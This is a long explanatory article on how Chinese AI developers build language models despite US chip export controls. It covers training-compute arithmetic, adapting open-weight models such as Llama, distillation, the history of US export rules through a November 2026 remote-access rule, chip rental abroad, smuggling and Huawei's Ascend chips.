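# How China develops AI with limited chips: adapted US open-weight models, regional state support and the capability gap

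## How language models are built and why chips limit China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese companies have still produced language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that remain within months of the best American ones. Some companies adapted models that US companies had put online for anyone to download. Others trained their models on the answers of US models they could not download, or found ways to get more out of each chip. Some also had help from a city, a province or a university. The value of each approach depends on how much computing it saves and at what stage of building a model.

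### From text to chatbot

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes each prediction using a very large set of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights after each prediction so that the right token becomes a little more likely next time.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs a huge and varied body of text through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia designs the ones developers most want. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but may well respond to a question with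 more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The US company Meta, for example, released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens of public text and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compared the model's answers and the training rewarded the kind they preferred. After post-training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, a stage called inference.

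### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for the cost of training, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to process the token, as the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, which adds another four.

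The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Meta reported that this run took 184,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which works out to about 127 trillion operations per second per chip. A thousand A100s would finish the run in under eight days. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on the same amount of text and took 9.3 times as many chip-hours, close to the tenfold increase the rule predicts.

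The rule needs a correction for many newer models, which use a "mixture of experts" design. Each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters used for that token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some 39 times the small Llama run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies similar arithmetic and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. So DeepSeek's low cost, which startled investors in January 2025, fits the rule. The company's newer flagship has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is more than twice as many parameters in total as V3, but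 the computation needed to train on each token rose by only about a third.

More compute produces a better model, but each further improvement requires a much larger increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured "loss", a score for how badly a model predicts text, and found that it falls as a power of the compute used, with an exponent of about 0.05. If the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, ten times as much lowers the loss by roughly 11 per cent. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips therefore ends up with a somewhat worse model. The formula does not show how much that difference matters to a user.

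### Where the chip-hours go

Pretraining uses most of the chip time needed to produce a single finished model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

That last share has since grown because developers now train models to reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded every stage of building Olmo 3, an American open model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training the shared base model took 1.12 million chip-hours. Turning that base into an ordinary assistant took another 7,000, and turning it into a reasoning model took 97,000. Most of the energy in the reasoning stage went into generating long practice answers for grading.

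The final run also accounts for the smaller part of the computing used to develop a model. Developers first try out many designs and data mixtures, and some runs fail. This work used 82 per cent of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, not counting the generation of artificial training data. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 excludes such work, as the company's report states. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the research computing budget at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 22.6 per cent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, also Chinese. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025.

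A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since the leaders have already found what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

Developers also need chips to serve users. Answering a user takes only the two operations per parameter and token needed for prediction, but these recur with every token, and reasoning models write many more tokens. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve customers. A chip shortage can therefore hurt even a developer that has enough chips for one big training run, because it needs the same machines for experiments and for customers. In a 2024 remark quoted in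 *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

### Open weights, closed weights and borrowing

A finished model is stored as a file of numbers. If the developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further, subject to its licence. If the developer keeps the file and lets people send requests over the internet, the model is closed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers differ in how much they release. Many people would call a model "open source" only if the developer also shared the training data and code, and few developers do.

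A developer short of chips can borrow from someone else's model in three ways, and each saves a different part of the work.

A developer can copy a published design. Research papers describe how many layers a model has, how tokens move through it and which training recipe worked. Copying lets the developer skip experiments and could greatly reduce the figures above, but the developer still has to do the full training run.

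A Chinese company with few chips can start from a model with open weights, whose developer has already paid for pretraining. Touvron and colleagues list this saving among their reasons for releasing Llama 2. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on another 20 billion tokens of Chinese text would take about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is one per cent of what Meta used to pretrain it. The adapted model keeps the original's size and many of its weaknesses.

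A developer can also collect a stronger model's outputs and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. This requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so it works on closed models too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. The developer still needs a decent base model to start from, and because distillation relies on a stronger model, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing one.

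Developers often mix these. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned open models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. The resulting small models imitated R1 and cost much less to run.

### The two shocks of late 2022

Meinhardt and colleagues date the present situation to two shocks from the United States. The first came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, announced licence requirements limiting both the chips China could buy and those it could make. Under the rules, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers would need a licence to supply China with certain advanced chips, computers containing them, or goods for supercomputers there. They would also need one to supply equipment to factories in China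 making chips above set levels, which for processors meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything more advanced. The bureau would presume refusal for Chinese-owned factories. It also barred Americans from helping these advanced factories without a licence.

The equipment rules took effect the same day and the chip rules on 21 October. The bureau cited weapons, military planning and surveillance as its reasons. It did not mention chatbots, which few people outside the field were thinking about at the time. It has since revised the chip limits more than once.

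That changed in November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened at home, five years after the government had published a national plan for AI. Chinese companies could now see what they needed to build, but the controls had cut off the best hardware for building it a few weeks earlier. Many began with the weights or the design of Meta's Llama models. Their reliance on US releases did not last. By August 2025, total downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

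### The main Chinese developers

Several Chinese model developers are large internet and technology companies. Alibaba, an e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models and has released many of them with open weights. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept its models largely closed. Its chatbot Doubao is the most-used AI app in China and had 100 million daily users over the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tencent, which operates the messaging service WeChat, has trailed Alibaba and ByteDance with its own models but has invested in several start-ups. Baidu, best known for its search engine, argued for closed models until June 2025, when it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Huawei also trains models but matters more as the maker of Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

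Among the start-ups, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from outside investors, with Tencent's backing. Moonshot AI, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models, which are strongest at programming and using software tools. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has some state funding. MiniMax makes video models as well as language models. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Chinese media and investors group Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax with Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI as the "AI tigers" (Interconnects, *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*).

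Some of the other models come from companies known for other products. Xiaomi, a phone maker, has published its MiMo models since 2025. The food-delivery company Meituan makes LongCat and trained version 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as the flagships of 2026, with no clear winner.

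No single official plan combines the responses to the chip controls. The companies compete fiercely with one another, as Gul stresses, and their choices depend on their businesses. Alibaba gives models away partly to bring customers to its cloud service. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no large cloud of their own in 2025 and worked with other companies' data centres. Baidu changed its strategy after rivals' free models put pressure on it.

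State support has mattered. The 2017 plan favoured open-source software, public money paid to train many of the engineers, and cities and provinces subsidise local AI firms for their own reasons. The foreign ministry presents open models abroad as a contrast to American restrictions. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the government has played a substantial role in open models, mainly by creating favourable conditions, with little direct subsidy to the developers. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support during its rise. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had made the company well known among AI researchers.

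## Which advanced chips Chinese developers can obtain

Chinese developers get advanced AI chips in four ways. They buy the Nvidia models that US licences allow, rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, buy smuggled ones, or use chips designed in China, mainly Huawei's. In November 2026, within days of each other, Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China and a new US rule began to restrict rental.

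### How US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which expresses how much arithmetic a chip can do at its theoretical best:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The formula counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. It also multiplies by bit length, to compensate for chips working faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the usual yardstick, can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is the same for 8-bit numbers because the chip does twice as many multiply-accumulates per second on them.

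TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory or how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and both matter a lot in practice. The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
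| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Refusal presumed until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Refusal presumed |

### The chips Nvidia made for China

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, just under the A100's score, and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia stayed below the connection threshold with the H800, sold in China from 2023, which matched the H100's TPP but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Slow connections hurt training because the chips have to keep sharing their results, but good engineers can work around part of the problem. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

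BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It replaced the connection-speed test with one for "performance density", according to a legal note on Mondaq. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area, and the test stops sellers from offering several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections, which ended legal sales of the H800.

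Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). A chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore poor for pretraining but good for serving users. It also suited the newer reasoning models, because their post-training consists largely of generating practice answers.

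In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in AI chips. The new threshold covered every HBM stack then in production, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The rule mattered most to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which had bought their HBM abroad.

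### Reversals in 2025

US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of some closed models. Many countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

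The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, promised in July to grant the licences, and agreed in August to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing had become less keen on the chip, and Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws. On 5 November, days after President Xi Jinping met President Trump in South Korea, Beijing ordered all state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025).

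Chips had also become a bargaining tool between the United States and China. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how the United States extended its controls to Chinese majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which US weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

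### The H200 in 2026

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law. The rule replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

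The rule requires exporters to show that the sales will not make US customers wait longer. They may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as they ship to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The rule keeps a presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre outside China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy China Strategically Incoherent and Unenforceable* argues that this restriction stops Chinese firms from using US chips to compete with US cloud providers abroad, but also ensures that the chips go to AI training and other sensitive uses inside China.

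By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Two months later, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The remaining obstacle was largely Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Beijing relented slightly in July, hoping to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received 10,000 H200s each, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

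Far more chips seem to have reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The two governments' rules may explain why they are in Hong Kong. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences cover up to about 100,000 chips per company and that Beijing wants most of them kept outside the mainland. The US rule does not let Chinese companies take them to third countries. Hong Kong meets both conditions because it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China.

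The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for roughly $900,000. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or Nvidia or its distributors may still own some of the chips.

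On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as a halt to all sales to China, which goes further than what she said. Her statement did not mention Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of these cards, worth over $35 billion at list price.

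Beijing has withheld approval for large shipments but has let several internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each. That is a small number by the standards of leading US developers, but 10,000 H200s could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about twelve days.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by sending its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, running the training there, and downloading the finished weights. Until November 2026, US law allowed this even for Blackwell chips, which no one could legally ship to China.

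Tan lists the main known cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. Tan judges that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

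Moonshot AI may have depended on rented chips more than any of these. Parekh, citing the technology publication The Information, writes that the vast majority of the company's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that those chips were vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The account gives no number of chips. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That sum would have paid for about 1,900 chips at the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese deal, though the terms may have been quite different.

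Washington had reasons to let Chinese firms keep renting advanced chips. Firms that rent pay US suppliers, and their use of US cloud services might let intelligence agencies watch what they build. The threat of cutting them off also gave Washington leverage in negotiations, which it would lose by carrying out the threat. Supporters of a ban argued that it made no sense to prohibit selling a chip to a customer who could still use it over the internet. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill to treat remote access as an export, the first time in 2024, but neither version had become law when the administration acted.

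### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips.

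Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two separate licence requirements. Under one, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, whether at a single site or across several that operate as one over a network.

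The other requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these five countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A data centre in Japan that rents to Tencent still falls under the worldwide requirement, even though Japan is not one of the five.

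In H100s, the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with 50,000 high-end chips, which gives the same result. The limit is about 330 chips for the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the limit if they were all B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are 45 times the limit.

A company could still do useful work under the threshold. With 760 H100s, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months or fine-tune an existing model in much less time, but it could not pretrain a 2026 frontier model in a reasonable time. Renting smaller numbers of chips at several unlinked sites would help with experiments and serving users, but not with a large training run, which needs closely connected chips.

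Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule's full effect will therefore not show before the spring. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This should matter to ByteDance, since TikTok runs on one.

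Enforcement looks difficult. Suppliers' liability depends on what they know, and Tan notes that a customer can hide behind shell companies or spread its work over several data centres. BIS already struggles to check where physical chips end up. The rule may also miss Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. Tan argued in May that BIS has little power over these companies. The House bill would give BIS that power.

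### Smuggling

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000, enough for several large training clusters. The United States cracked down on smuggling about a year before the remote access rule, and Chinese developers turned more to renting chips, according to Parekh.

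The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but nobody has established how many of those chips, if any, reached China.

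Prices give some indirect evidence that the illegal supply of advanced chips falls well short of demand. By the end of October 2026, the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Servers with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan.

### Huawei's output

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of its B300. Because Huawei's chips are both fewer and less powerful, the total compute it produces is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

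At half an H100 each, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong, if it is real, is equivalent to about four-fifths of Huawei's output for the year, and Beijing has so far kept most of it out of mainland China. Chinese officials are evidently willing to give up a lot of computing power now to guarantee customers for domestic chips.

Manufacturing is the main constraint. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Making the densest chips requires advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and export controls keep these machines out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese replacements before 2030.

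Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) add a second constraint. Without imported HBM, Huawei depends on old stocks and Chinese production. In 2025 it announced HBM of its own design for the Ascend 950. Extra processors are of little use without memory, so an HBM shortage could limit Huawei's output even if SMIC's factories improve.

In its published roadmap, Huawei aims to improve its Ascend chips sevenfold over two generations, which would bring them level with the B300 that Nvidia already sells. Huawei cannot shrink its transistors fast enough, so it plans to make the chips larger, although larger chips cost more and are more likely to contain defects. It will also design them to do more work in low-precision formats, which developers increasingly use. From 2030, it hopes to stack layers of processor circuits. Nvidia reportedly plans to do this in 2028, with denser layers.

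Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, in which neighbouring chips communicate quickly and distant ones more slowly. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the total compute it produces.

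### Comparing the two countries

The factor of 25 compares two companies, so it does not measure the gap between China and the United States. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Chinese developers can also buy from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and other domestic suppliers, and they still have the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. But the data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have grown more secretive. The study also counted supercomputers by location, so a data centre in Malaysia whose customers were all Chinese would not count towards China.

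Individual sites show a wider gap. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes too few chips, and each does less work per unit of energy.

### Running models on Ascend and training them

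Huawei's Ascend chips do better at inference than at training. A service with a million users can spread them across many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, a few people wait longer for an answer. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results at every step. One slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others, and a software error can ruin weeks of work. Nvidia's software has been used for large training runs for many more years than Huawei's.

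In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is good evidence that the chips can serve a popular model at scale, but not that they could have trained it.

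Chinese chips can train large models, as Meituan showed with LongCat 2.0. It is less clear whether they can do so as quickly and cheaply as Nvidia's, and Chinese officials seem to doubt it. In July 2026, officials told companies they could buy some H200s, with the total to stay below 200,000. They reportedly meant these chips for training and wanted inference to run on Chinese processors. This division makes sense during a shortage because using Ascend chips to answer users' questions frees Nvidia chips for training.

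## How Chinese developers adapted US open-weight models

Llama was the obvious model for a Chinese developer short of chips to adapt in 2023. Meta released it that February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, but mostly in English. Meta had trained it on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens of English and a little text in other European languages, and it could process some Chinese but generated it poorly.

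Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, described a way to fix this and published their models and training scripts. They used at most 48 chips at once, all mid-range Nvidia A40s. They also tested the models at different stages, so readers can see which changes helped.

### A Chinese vocabulary

Before a model reads any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary had 32,000 entries and covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, while ordinary Chinese text uses several thousand. The tokenizer split every other character into the bytes that encode it, usually three. Chinese text therefore became long sequences of tokens that were slow to process. It was also harder for the model to learn, because the same bytes appear in unrelated characters and in other languages.

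Cui and colleagues trained a 20,000-entry tokenizer on Chinese text and merged its vocabulary with Llama's. About 2,000 entries were in both, so the merged vocabulary had 49,953. In their example, Llama's tokenizer split a 28-character sentence about artificial intelligence into 35 tokens, partly because it broke three of the characters into bytes. The merged tokenizer produced 16, because it could treat whole words such as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") as single tokens.

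The adapted model generally needed about half as many tokens as the original for the same Chinese text. Since more tokens take more computation, it could write Chinese about twice as fast on the same chips. It could also take in about twice as much Chinese text at once.

A larger vocabulary needs more parameters. The model stores one row of numbers for each token it can take as input and another for each token it can output, and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama each row has 4,096 numbers. The 17,953 new tokens therefore added about 147 million parameters, or 2 per cent of the model. The new rows initially held no information about what the tokens meant, so the model had to be trained on Chinese text to learn it.

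### Continued pretraining

The next step was continued pretraining, in which the model kept training to predict the next token, but now on Chinese text. Cui and colleagues used 20 gigabytes of general Chinese text for their basic models and 120 gigabytes for a "Plus" series, which added web pages and encyclopedias. Assuming three bytes per character and the example sentence's ratio of tokens to characters, these amounts equal roughly 4 billion and 23 billion tokens. Training made a single pass through the text.

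The developers trained the smallest model in two stages. They first trained only the input token embeddings and kept everything else fixed, so that the unfamiliar tokens would disturb the original model as little as possible. Then they trained other parts too. They dropped this procedure for the other models because it proved less efficient.

### Low-rank adaptation

Training a model takes far more memory than running it because the usual algorithm stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, including a running average of recent adjustments. Cui and colleagues avoided most of this extra memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021).

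Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. With a "rank" of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that come in to just 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. Training changes only A and B. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

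8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million values, so LoRA trains 0.4 per cent as many.

The correction BA has the same dimensions as W₀ but is much less flexible, because everything it does passes through those eight numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only simple corrections of this kind. In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. They set B to zero at the start of training, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W₀, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

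LoRA saves more memory than time. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes but shortened training by only about a quarter. Every token must still pass through the whole model, and the algorithm must trace each error back through it. Full training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these calculate changes to the weights, and LoRA avoids most of that work, so it can save at most about a third of the computation.

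The matrices in the 7-billion-parameter Llama are the size used in the example. For the first Chinese version, Cui and colleagues applied LoRA to four of them in each of the 32 layers, which meant training 8.4 million values, or 0.12 per cent of the model. They also trained the vocabulary tables in full, and these held about 409 million values, so nearly all the values they changed belonged to the vocabulary.

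### Following instructions

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the resulting base model on pairs of instructions and answers to turn it into an assistant. They called this version Chinese Alpaca, after a similar project at Stanford. The basic 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions used 2 to 3 million pairs, and the other versions used 4 million or more. The pairs included translations, Chinese language exercises and Stanford's examples in both English and Chinese. Many of the remaining pairs came from ChatGPT, so the project drew on a closed US model as well as an open one.

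They tested the models on C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese covering 52 subjects. A model that guesses at random would average 25 per cent. The scores below are the percentages of test questions answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Original Llama | After 20 GB of Chinese text | After 20 GB and instructions | After 120 GB and instructions |
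|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26.7 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | 28.5 | 29.2 | 36.7 | 41.5 |
| 33 billion | 32.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 | – |

Continued pretraining on its own hardly raised the scores. After training on 120 gigabytes of Chinese text, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27.8, slightly below its starting score. Most of the improvement came after instruction tuning, perhaps partly because it taught the model how to answer questions. The extra Chinese text may have helped once the model could follow instructions, but the Plus models were also tuned with more instruction pairs and a higher LoRA rank, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the text.

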